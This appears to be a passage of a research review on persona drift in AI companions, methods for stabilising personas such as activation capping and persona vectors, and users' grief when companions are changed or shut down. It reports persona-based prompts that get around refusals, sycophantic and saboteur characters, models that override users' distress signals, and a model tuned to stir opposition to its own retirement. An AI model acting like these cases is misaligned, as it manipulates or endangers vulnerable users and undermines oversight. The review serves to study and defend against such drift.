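When the users escalated in all three ways, the Gemini and Grok models' scores rose during the conversation. Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting that it had human qualities rose by an average of 0.34 points per turn. GPT-5's scores stayed level, although its replies were still more reinforcing than in the control conversations. The scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed level or fell. In a single longer trial of 36 turns, a Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved".

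A Claude model rating other Claude models might be lenient, so Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the same replies. It ranked the eight models in almost the same order, but the highest average score was only 2.4 times the lowest, compared with 7.1 times when the Claude model was the judge. Fewer of the increases over the control conversations were statistically significant. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the size of the differences, though no human raters have checked either.

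Models from the same company behaved alike regardless of size, which Singh and colleagues attribute to how each company trains its assistant. If they are right, a general assistant can stay steady with a lonely, attached user, and the drift in Qwen and Llama was avoidable. However, the scores cannot show whether a Gemini model that declares its devotion has left its default persona, because that persona may respond this way when a user asks for closeness.

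### Where long conversations settle

A conversation that drifts away from the default assistant persona might keep changing or settle into a stable pattern. In most research on this question, a model talks to a copy of itself instead of a human. If conversations with different starting points keep ending in the same kind of exchange, researchers call that end state an attractor.

The best-known example comes from Claude Opus 4. More than 90% of its conversations with itself went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026). Anthropic, its developer, named this state "spiritual bliss". Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* proposes that a slight bias towards such subjects grows because each reply builds on the one before.

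Other attractors are more mundane. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes 30-turn conversations between two copies of the same model, started from five open-ended prompts. Each model reached roughly the same end state every time. In one conversation, the copies kept repeating the same two lines about climbing grades. A commenter on the post tried GPT-4o and got pages of plans for "stakeholder engagement", with headings and numbered steps. These plans resemble an exaggerated version of the assistant more than a departure from it.

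Ko and Geiping ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and compared the final replies with an embedding model. When a model debated a copy of itself, its final replies clustered apart from those of every other model. The same happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing sides. When two different models debated, their replies became more alike, but some models shifted more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano changed easily. Because the outcome depends on both participants, results from a model talking to itself may not apply to a model talking to a person. The risk of similar drift may be greatest when a user echoes the chatbot's language, since that is closest to the chatbot talking to a copy of itself.

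Models can settle into a strange state without becoming less safe. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages, then asked them hazardous science questions. The models answered more safely after these dialogues than before, and most safely after dialogues that had reached spiritual bliss. The mystical language of that state resembles what Lu and colleagues got by pushing models far from the assistant, so it is probably a counterexample to the idea that models become harmful when they move away from the assistant. But the study did not measure where the models were on the axis, and declining a chemistry question takes different abilities from noticing that someone is suicidal.

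### Do the two kinds of drift conflict?

The models moved towards the default assistant in the experiments with Gaston, Lestat and the other fictional characters, but away from it in the therapy-like conversations. These settings are very different, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting persona | A fictional character in the system prompt | The default assistant, with no system prompt |
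| User messages | Interview questions or everyday tasks, almost none of them emotional | Coding, writing, therapy-like talk or philosophy |
| Length | 102 rounds | Up to 15 turns |
| What they measured | The content of the replies | Activations during the replies |
| Direction of movement | Towards the assistant, faster during tasks | Away from the assistant in therapy-like and philosophical talk |

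The results were consistent where the two experiments' settings overlapped. In both, the replies moved towards whichever character the recent messages called for. Practical requests made the fictional characters fade faster and brought the insider-trading broker back to being Qwen. The fictional characters lasted longer in interviews, and asking the broker about its background similarly moved Qwen away from the assistant.

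Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, may strengthen this effect. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that sycophancy draws models away from characters who behave in socially unexpected ways, so a prickly companion might gradually become agreeable. It could also lead a cautious assistant to go along with a user's despair. Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's support for the user's theory of AI sentience as sycophantic.

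The latest messages cannot explain everything, because the fictional characters eventually faded even in interviews with no practical tasks. Training also seems to make the model tend toward the default assistant. Fraile Navarro similarly suggests that Paul's description was keeping the model away from its trained default.

Both effects would apply at once to a companion with an assigned character and a distressed user. If someone told Nora about a death in the family every night, the description of her character would lose influence, letting the default assistant return, while the user's grief would push the model away from that assistant. The model could become a devoted confidant who is neither Nora nor the assistant. Neither experiment tested this combination.

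*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults. The assistant strayed from its assigned role at least once in 160 of them. It strayed less often in social sessions than in those about memory and thinking, and most often in sessions on physical wellness, where straying peaked at 38% of replies about two-thirds of the way through. So personal talk need not weaken a role more than practical talk does, at least when the role was designed for it. But straying mostly meant doing something outside the assistant's assigned function or overstepping its limits, and a chatbot could do either while still sounding like the default assistant.

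## Methods for keeping a persona stable

Anyone who runs a companion can repeat the persona's description in the prompt or insert a short exchange that restores the persona. A company with access to the model's weights can also train the persona into the model, or read and alter its activations as it writes. These last two methods can keep a persona more stable, but the best-tested of them keeps the model in its default assistant persona, which suits a general chatbot better than a companion like Nora.

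### Reminders in the prompt

The simplest fix is to repeat the character's description near the end of the model's input. In September 2026, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared ways of doing this in 1,200 simulated conversations, using GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and gave 14 replies per conversation. Judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54, so a falling score meant that the model was drifting from the character.

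In some conversations, the model received its full persona description again, and in others it received a two-sentence reminder to remember its persona. These reminders came either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the score moved about 4.3 points from its first value. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a new instruction about whichever behaviours had slipped.

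| Reminder | First score | Last score | Slowing of the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Sending reminders only after the character drifted had no overall advantage over sending them on a schedule. The character has to slip before a reminder is triggered, and triggered reminders were also more frequent than scheduled ones. The content of the reminders mattered more than their timing. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, which had no significant effect when the student's symptoms were moderate. A companion with a subtle personality may therefore need its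 whole description repeated.

The 87% figure is less reliable because the model that wrote the tailored instructions worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored. The percentages also cover only the period after the second rating, when reminders could first take effect. With tailored instructions, the score fell by 7.7 points overall, about 6 of them before the first instruction arrived, so reminders should probably start within the first few exchanges.

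The reminders also need to continue. Each one stayed in the input for one reply, and scores fell by about five points between ratings when no reminder came. Similarly, Fraile Navarro's assistant Paul stayed in character whenever his description was included on every turn.

Findings about a simulated student's inattention may not apply to a companion's warmth. The friend in these conversations also never mentioned the student's persona, whereas a user who calls Nora by name and asks about the lighthouse reminds the model of its persona. Care sessions offer some evidence on when models need help staying in persona in real conversations. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, straying was rare at the start of five of the six session types and most common in the later middle. In mental health check-ins, it peaked at 20% of replies between 70% and 80% of the way through.

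A reminder can also include more than the original description. The software in *AI YOU Town* keeps a record of the character's identity, speaking style, values, limits and recent commitments, and updates it during the conversation. This could stop Nora from giving a different account of her childhood each week. But if the software records a lapse as a new belief, the next reminder will make it part of her character.

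### A short anchoring exchange

An anchor is a scripted exchange that the software inserts into a conversation, as if the user and the chatbot had just had it. The one in *ContextEcho* is about 78 tokens long. Its first message reminds the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or continuity between sessions, and that "you don't have relational opinions about the user". The second asks for a one-line computer command with no introduction and gives an example. A scripted acknowledgement follows each.

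The researchers tested 23 models from ten organisations on a real programming session of 1,242 user turns. At 12 points in the session, they copied the conversation, asked the model a question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower in the session than after meaningless filler of the same length. Among newer models tested on other sessions in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 1.20 points lower and GPT-6's score hardly changed. Inserting the anchor once brought nearly all of the original 23 models close to the maximum score.

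However, the anchor states that the model has no preferences, and several of the questions then ask about its preferences, so a high score may show only that the model followed a recent instruction. Further tests on Claude Sonnet 5 support this reading. Its average score was 1.54 with no anchor, 2.00 after an unrelated exchange about converting units, 2.91 after the anchor, and 2.99 when the researchers simply stated the anchor's instructions twice. The anchor's advantage over repetition is that it uses half as many tokens and that a single insertion still worked about 100 messages later.

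Coding sessions are a poor guide to companions, because behaviour that counts as drift in a coding session is often what a companion's user wants. Nora is supposed to have favourite books and remember last week, so this identity reminder would suppress her persona. The reminder's position in the conversation may be more useful than its wording. In one comparison, it worked better for all four Claude models as a recent user message than in the system prompt. A companion's reminder could be a short exchange in which Nora sounds like herself, though *ContextEcho* did not test one.

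### Training the character into the weights

Developers can also train the model to stay consistent instead of adding reminders, which take up space in every conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a judge model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the character's description, its earlier lines or its answers to questions about itself. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. This cut inconsistency by more than 55%, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift*.

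A single score gives little information about which words were out of character. *OSPD* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for one by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a full character profile and the student only a brief summary. The student writes its side of a conversation, and training moves its word probabilities towards those the teacher would have assigned at each point. Because these conversations include the student's own mistakes, it can learn to recover from them. The teacher's predictions were very confident for a few words that define the character and much less confident for generic remarks, and the training method treats these two cases differently. On three role-play benchmarks, the method produced more consistent characters than ordinary fine-tuning or multi-turn reinforcement learning.

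Character training makes a new character the model's default. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) started with about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous, a poetic and a loving one. They had a larger model answer questions while following these statements, then trained three small models to favor its answers over their own. They then trained each small model further on 10,000 reflections it had written about its new character and 2,000 conversations it had held with itself.

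To measure the change, the researchers had the models choose one of two traits to adopt, and a judge model inferred the choice from the reply. The three models' resulting rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the same statements had given different models similar characters. The trained characters also withstood attempts to break them better than characters created by prompts or by altering activations, with little or no loss of general ability. However, a character that resists attacks may still drift over months of friendly conversation, and all three models were small.

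Training can also make a bad character stable. Two of the 11 trained characters were a flatterer that always agrees and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. If a company trains a companion to keep users talking, consistency training will preserve that behavior too. Cost also limits this method, since a company can train one flagship companion much more easily than every character its users invent.

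### Persona vectors and preventative steering

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy. Researchers start with a description of the trait and collect some replies that show it and some that do not. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

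The Assistant Axis comes from a similar subtraction. Projecting a new reply onto a persona vector measures how strongly the reply expresses the trait. This measurement may rise before a human reader notices a change. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) describes a display that shows users these measurements after every turn. The display could show, for example, that a chatbot became more romantic after the user mentioned feeling lonely.

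A monitor should measure a model's position on the Assistant Axis only during the model's own words. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) tracked Qwen's position during one of Lu and colleagues' conversations. While Qwen was processing the user's words, its position was much the same whether or not the researchers were holding its replies near the assistant end of the axis, so those readings seemed to describe the user.

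The assistant's projection also varies by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), it was about 47 in languages with plenty of training text, 37 in a middle group and 20 in languages with little. An alarm set for English could go off constantly in the last group, even if nothing was wrong.

An operator can also subtract a trait's persona vector from the model's activations during a conversation to weaken that trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during training. Suppose a company trains its companion Nora on transcripts that are warm but full of flattery. Learning to reproduce them would normally shift the model's weights towards sycophancy. With the sycophancy vector added to its activations, the model can match the flattering text without that shift. Engineers remove the vector before release, which should leave Nora with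 the warmth but less of the flattery.

Reducing one trait could still affect another. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that earlier work favoured the method because models kept their abilities, but had not checked whether they still refused dangerous requests. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), steering edits built into the weights of five models survived further training, but the behaviour they had produced sometimes reverted, so a company would have to test the behaviour again after every update.

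### Capping activations

Lu and colleagues developed activation capping to keep a model near its default assistant. Steering adds the same push to every reply, whereas capping acts only when the activations fall below a set position on the Assistant Axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the threshold. If τ is 3.5 and the projection is 2.0, the projection minus τ is −1.5, so the formula adds 1.5 × v and the projection becomes 3.5. If the projection is instead 4.2, the difference is 0.7, and the minimum of 0.7 and 0 is 0, so h doesn't change. In both cases, the part of h at right angles to the axis stays the same.

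The researchers chose the threshold from the projections of the default assistant's answers and of the answers the models gave in other roles. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability, and it was also close to the default assistant's average. The cap is therefore fairly tight, and it probably adjusts many ordinary replies slightly as well as correcting those that have drifted. Changing a single layer had little effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

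Lu and colleagues tested the cap on 1,100 prompts that used an assigned persona to get around the model's refusals. It reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Without the cap, such prompts had succeeded between 65% and 88% of the time across the models in the study, so roughly a quarter to a third would still work after a cut of that size. The capped models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But the researchers chose the best setting by comparing many on these same tests, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is.

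The cap also changed the replies in Lu and colleagues' three distress conversations. Qwen became more measured about AI consciousness and encouraged the isolated user to seek out other people. Llama recognised another user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The test reused the users' messages from the original conversations, so nobody knows how a real person would have responded to the more careful replies. The researchers do not claim that these replies were the best possible.

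An experiment in *ContextEcho* suggests that an assistant-like projection doesn't guarantee assistant-like behaviour. After a long coding session, the researchers pushed Qwen back towards the assistant end of the axis. Its projection recovered, but its answers became slightly less assistant-like. The result doesn't refute capping, because the researchers instead added a constant push at one layer.

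### Why a cap may weaken a companion

A model could have the projection of 2.0 in the worked example while encouraging a lonely user to cut off their friends, or while playing Nora perfectly in character and telling a dry story about the lighthouse. The cap would raise the projection to 3.5 in both cases, because the axis measures distance from the default assistant.

It is uncertain how much of Nora's persona would survive capping. When Lu and colleagues capped Qwen in the insider-trading conversation, it still accepted the role of the broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. With capping, Nora might likewise keep her name and her lighthouse but take on the assistant's manner. None of the four ability tests measures persona fidelity, so a model could score well on them even after losing part of its persona.

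*Many Are My Names* (2026) broke a model's activations into simpler components and found a group that was almost inactive when the model answered as the assistant, active in role-play, and much more active in stories. Altering these components moved the model between the assistant and a role-play character. The model may therefore use some of the same components to play a character as to tell a story. If so, pushing it towards the assistant could weaken both abilities, which a companion needs.

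An operator could instead calculate a direction for Nora herself and set a minimum on that. This would keep her voice stable, but the same method would also stabilize a cruel character. A more selective option is to limit one harmful trait, such as sycophancy, and leave the rest of the character unconstrained. The operator could do this by replacing "min" with "max" in the formula, which turns the minimum into a maximum, and applying it to the vector for sycophancy. Lu and colleagues mention the reversed formula, but their results are for the minimum.

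### A flexible character with fixed limits

A companion needs some rules that apply however its voice and mood change. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case, a fantasy villain called Lord Malachar who had to stay menacing and never admit to being in a game. But he had to lower the intensity or pause at once if the player used a safeword, asked to stop, said they were uncomfortable or showed real distress. He could stay lightly in character while doing so.

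Another model simulated the users in 240 conversations with each of three models. Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B overrode the user's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly failed by breaking character, which it did in 73%. Claude would therefore rank first of the three on a test that counted only safety failures, but last on a test of persona fidelity alone.

These rates do not measure how often real players would encounter the problem, because the software deliberately searched for situations that would test the rules. The conversations were also only eight turns long. The instructions may have caused some of the failures, because they included the rule about safety signals but ended by telling the model to stay in character at all times. A companion's description should clearly state which rule takes priority.

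Ghate and colleagues suggest that a role is most fragile where it conflicts with a model's habits from training, such as Claude's caution. If so, an operator cannot assume that a description that worked in one model will work in another, and may need different wording or extra training to set the same limits.

Many AI companions use the same prompt to set the persona and the safety limits. The prompt in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026) tells the model to keep a consistent identity, avoid encouraging self-harm and redirect unsafe requests. Fourteen participants commented on the companion's stable personality or tone, which is encouraging, but their comments don't show whether it kept to the safety limits. In a long conversation, the persona and the limits can both lose influence over the model's replies.

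A separate model that doesn't play the character can check the companion's replies. The judge in *CompanionSafe* (2026) labels a whole dialogue by the companion's worst reply, so a later safe reply does not cancel an earlier unsafe one. In a live product, a similar checker could screen each reply.

But if the checker replaces Nora with a standard crisis message, a frightened user may feel that she has left at the worst moment. A gentler option would be for Nora to respond properly to the crisis in her own voice. Maiya and colleagues trained sarcastic, casual and poetic versions of the same model, and when a user asked where to buy steroids, all three declined to help while staying in character. If Nora could do the same in a crisis, the checker would need to step in only when she failed to respond properly.

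## When the operator changes or closes a companion

An operator can change or end Nora overnight by replacing the model, rewriting her description, deleting her stored memories or going out of business. Even a small edit to the settings reaches every user at once. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote part of the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational, according to its *Model release notes*.

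*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 disruptive changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, the operator closed a service or withdrew a character or model. Seven reduced how much people could talk or how much history they could keep. For example, the companion app Chai tried showing users only their last 14 days of chat. Five narrowed what the companion would discuss, four changed the underlying model, two removed one way of reaching the companion, and one removed a feature. Safety concerns or outside rules, including copyright claims and app-store policies, prompted half of the changes.

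### Two updates that users mourned

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors. Luka, Replika's developer, then removed erotic role-play for everyone, including adults outside Italy, without telling users first. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject." Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

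The second update came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. OpenAI had publicised the launch but, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, removed the old models without warning.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the two cases in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, classifying 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Boles (2026) reports in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues* that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Users of both products expressed identity discontinuity, describing their chatbot as "gone" or "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms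 such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These percentages do not apply to all posts or to all users.

The classification detects wording and cannot diagnose anyone, and people who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably among its heaviest users. The team's earlier paper on the Replika update, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), counted an average of 93 posts a day before the update and 374 afterwards. If upset people post more, the share of negative posts rises even when most users feel no different. The labels were also rough. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad and found explicit sadness in 65, and 40 linked it to the total loss of the companion.

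Still, the update probably caused much of the reaction. Negative posts did not rise similarly during the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts.

### Experiments with imagined updates

To test cause and effect more directly, De Freitas and colleagues ran two experiments with users of companion apps, one with 320 participants and the other with 302. They randomly assigned each participant to imagine one version of an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion on a 100-point scale.

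| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning |
|---|---|---|
| First | No change | 8.5 |
| First | No change, with an option to go back | 16.2 |
| First | The companion turns cold | 50.6 |
| First | The companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39.0 |
| Second | No change | 13.9 |
| Second | The companion understands language better | 21.4 |
| Second | The companion can talk to, and love, many more users at once | 40.0 |

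When a companion had turned cold, participants mourned less if they could go back to the earlier version, but still far more than participants whose companion had not changed. Among those with an unchanged companion, the same option increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. The second experiment suggests that users can also mourn after an upgrade. Participants agreed that both new versions were technically more capable, but they mourned the original more in both cases, and most when the upgrade made the relationship less exclusive.

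People are not always good at predicting their feelings, so these scores are better evidence of which changes hurt more than of how strongly people would really react. In an earlier survey, 120 Replika users gave the imagined loss of their Replika a mourning score of 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand.

### What made some changes worse than others

Do and colleagues had enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of their 30 disruptions, using about 7.1 million posts and comments. Software estimated the daily share that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. In simplified form, the researchers modelled each share as

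log-odds on day t = baseline + trend × t + controls + D × (θ + ψ × t)

Here t is the number of days from the disruption, and D is 0 before it and 1 from then on. θ is the immediate jump, and ψ is the change in the daily trend afterwards. The controls are the same measures from three other forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which help to separate the disruption's effects from those of other events that week.

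In a disruption with average risk factors, the odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5% (θ = 0.109, and e^0.109 ≈ 1.115). If 1% of posts had contained such language before, 1.11% would afterwards, or roughly one more post in every 900. The odds of anxious language rose by 10.1% and of stressed language by 5.8%. Stressed language then declined at a rate that would cancel the initial rise after about 15 days, slightly longer than the 14 days the study covered.

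These averages combine disruptions with very different effects. When a disruption removed or restricted something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or intimate conversation, the increase in the odds of suicidal language was 46% larger than in other disruptions, and the increase for loneliness was 35% larger. When the operator gave users no practical help with the change, the increase for loneliness was 49% larger. A total shutdown and a new content filter can therefore do similar harm if both end the part of the relationship that a user valued.

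All of these estimates are uncertain because they come from only 19 disruptions, and the 95% interval for the average rise in suicidal language includes zero. The researchers included a change only if they found documented complaints about it, except when people lost access to the companion completely. Changes that users accepted quietly are therefore mostly missing, and the averages are probably higher than they would be for updates in general.

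### GPT-4o comes back and goes again

OpenAI returned GPT-4o to paying users within days of the August 2025 protests. A user movement, #keep4o, then campaigned for the model to stay and also objected to ChatGPT switching models during conversations. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that from September, ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through an emotional or sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, so someone who used GPT-4o for comfort could lose it when they most wanted it.

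On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that newer models offered more personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The 0.1% probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o, because only paying users had access after it was restored. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users revolted a second time before the removal date, partly over the replacement's colder personality.

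Wu collected 61,846 posts from the movement on X and had a language model sort them by theme, reason and demand. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included the value they had built up through long use and that they thought the replacement was inadequate. People who had accepted the change had little reason to use the hashtag, so the posts can show why users objected but not how common the objections were.

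One of the replacements was also short-lived. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had named as one of two models shaped by feedback about GPT-4o, left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still reach a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but Wu notes that the newest fixed version there dates from November 2024, so it is not quite the model people were talking to in 2025.

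### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company was already facing investigations and lawsuits over harm to children. Disney then offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology. That left the app, the brand, the models and the user accounts for other bidders.

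In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.AI and its users' data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract of 5 November contained none of them. Any such protection would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as the court's order. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, the first disclosed bidder, offered $10 million for the app. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the company was formed one day before its bid and that the deal put no privacy limits on it.

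By late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were asking the court to reject the planned sale, which involved data from more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million minors' accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes a release from California's attorney general that lists chat histories, IP addresses and risk scores among the data and describes users confiding in "therapist" and "physician" characters. The release also cites the privacy policy, in which the company told users that it did not sell their personal information.

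The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. Reported prices differ because they cover different things. The $10 million was the opening bid. The winning bid was worth over $32 million, with $24.7 million in cash and the rest in other consideration. The cash amount is the figure given in The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney's $20 million is separate.

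As of 5 December, neither sale is final. The court will consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to close them around the end of the month. Under the announced terms, adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* states that the buyer would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data, which meets one of the states' main objections. This exclusion does not limit what the buyer may do with adults' conversations, though the company says the buyer is committed to its existing privacy standards.

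The main support for adults is uninterrupted access. The announcement mentions no export tool, farewell period or mental health help, and does not explain what will happen to the characters and chats that younger users leave behind.

### When a safer update takes something away

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Few people could have grown attached to that version in so short a time, so removing it was comparatively easy. By August, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on it in several ways, including by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. But the people this change is supposed to protect are also the most likely to grieve for the old model.

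Users' grief alone does not prove that the change was a mistake. Someone who relied on constant agreement might feel worse for two weeks and better for the following year, but the Reddit studies stopped after 14 or 30 days. A campaign to save a model is also poor evidence that the model was good for its users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

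However, a colder chatbot is not necessarily safer. Researchers at Hugging Face, an AI company, tested GPT-5 on more than 350 prompts, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*. When users shared vulnerabilities, GPT-5 suggested talking to a human half as often as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. The comparison was with o3, not GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's users were better off. But it suggests that a company can make a chatbot less warm without adding the behaviour that protects people.

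The conflict would be smaller if operators changed only the behaviour that causes harm. Nora could stop endorsing a user's plan to cut off their friends and still keep her humour, her lighthouse and her memory of the job interview. Replika's update was much broader. The regulator was concerned about children, but the company removed a feature for adults worldwide, and later restored it for many of them.

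### Ways to change or end a companion

Advance notice takes little effort, and one small experiment supports it. In *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), 26 people interacted with an AI companion that was then ended either suddenly or after a warning. The warning reduced the sense of loss, particularly sadness, and helped most those who felt a stronger bond. But these people had only just met the companion. The companion app Soulmate gave users about a week's notice before it closed, and most of the 58 users in a study that Do and colleagues review still described a complex emotional loss, often as a kind of death. In Do and colleagues' own data, poor communication about a change had no clear effect on users' immediate reaction, but depressed language then grew by about 1.4% a day more than after well-announced changes.

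None of these studies tested whether gradual change is gentler on users. If the operator does not announce a gradual change, users may spend months wondering whether something is wrong. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, 22% of the discussions about models described a companion's personality drifting even though the version had not changed. An announced overlap, in which people can use both the old and new versions, would avoid that uncertainty. The six months between GPT-4o's return and its retirement worked roughly this way. Most use moved to newer models, but a committed group never accepted them.

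Exporting conversations and memories lets users keep a record and try to rebuild the companion elsewhere. When the company behind Pi, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation, turned to business customers, it gave users an export tool. An export cannot include the old model's weights, however, so the rebuilt companion may know about a user's job interview but sound unfamiliar. Members of the Reddit forum had mixed results when they moved companions to GPT-5. Do and colleagues found less loneliness when disruptions came with practical support, but they grouped exports with refunds, farewells, continued access and mental health resources, so their result can't show that exports help on their own.

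Continued access to the old model preserves the most, including the old model's faults. The imagined-update experiment gives this option some support: mourning was 39 instead of 51. An operator could reasonably refuse access to a model that encourages self-harm, but grant it when users mainly object to the new version's style. Access also depends on the operator staying in business. When the maker of Moxie, a robot companion for children aged five to ten, ran out of funding, it released OpenMoxie so that the robot's basic functions could keep working without the company's servers.

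*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that companies face few expectations to provide continuity plans or help users with the transition. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found no major platform that had deliberately designed how its companions end. The second paper recommends telling users plainly whether the loss is permanent, then pointing them towards other people. Its analysis of five Reddit communities suggests that endings bring more closure when the user chooses them. An operator shutting down Nora could therefore let each user decide when to have a last conversation before the closing date.

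## How relationship-seeking behaviour produces attachment and dependence

The people who mourned Replika or GPT-4o were already attached, so their grief doesn't show how the attachment began. The chatbot's warmth may have drawn them in, or they may have been lonely and would have bonded with almost anything that replied. Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of warmth by randomly assigning UK adults to chatbots with different amounts of relationship-seeking behaviour. This behaviour consists of cues that invite a bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal investment. Over a month, people with the warmer chatbots became somewhat more attached but no healthier. It is harder to say whether any of them became dependent, partly because researchers use that word to mean several things.

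### Attachment, heavy use, reliance and dependence

Suppose four people each spend an hour a day with Nora, an AI companion. Ana finds her funny. Ben has her check every email before he sends it. Carla feels close to her and would miss her. Dev turns to her whenever he is upset, has tried three times to cut down, and no longer sees his friends. A log of time spent would look the same for all four. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, extra reassurance or a more central role in managing emotions.

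*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) distinguishes reliance, attachment and dependence. By these definitions, Ben relies on Nora because he delegates a task to her, and Carla is attached because the relationship matters to her emotionally. Yan reserves "dependence" for impaired control or harm to a person's life, which applies only to Dev among the four.

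Researchers try to measure these differences with questionnaires. Most of the examples below come from Kirk and colleagues, but the one for dependence comes from a questionnaire on problematic use described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*.

| What it measures | Example | Why a high score may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | How often the person uses AI for company or support, from "Never" to "Every day" | The person may simply enjoy it |
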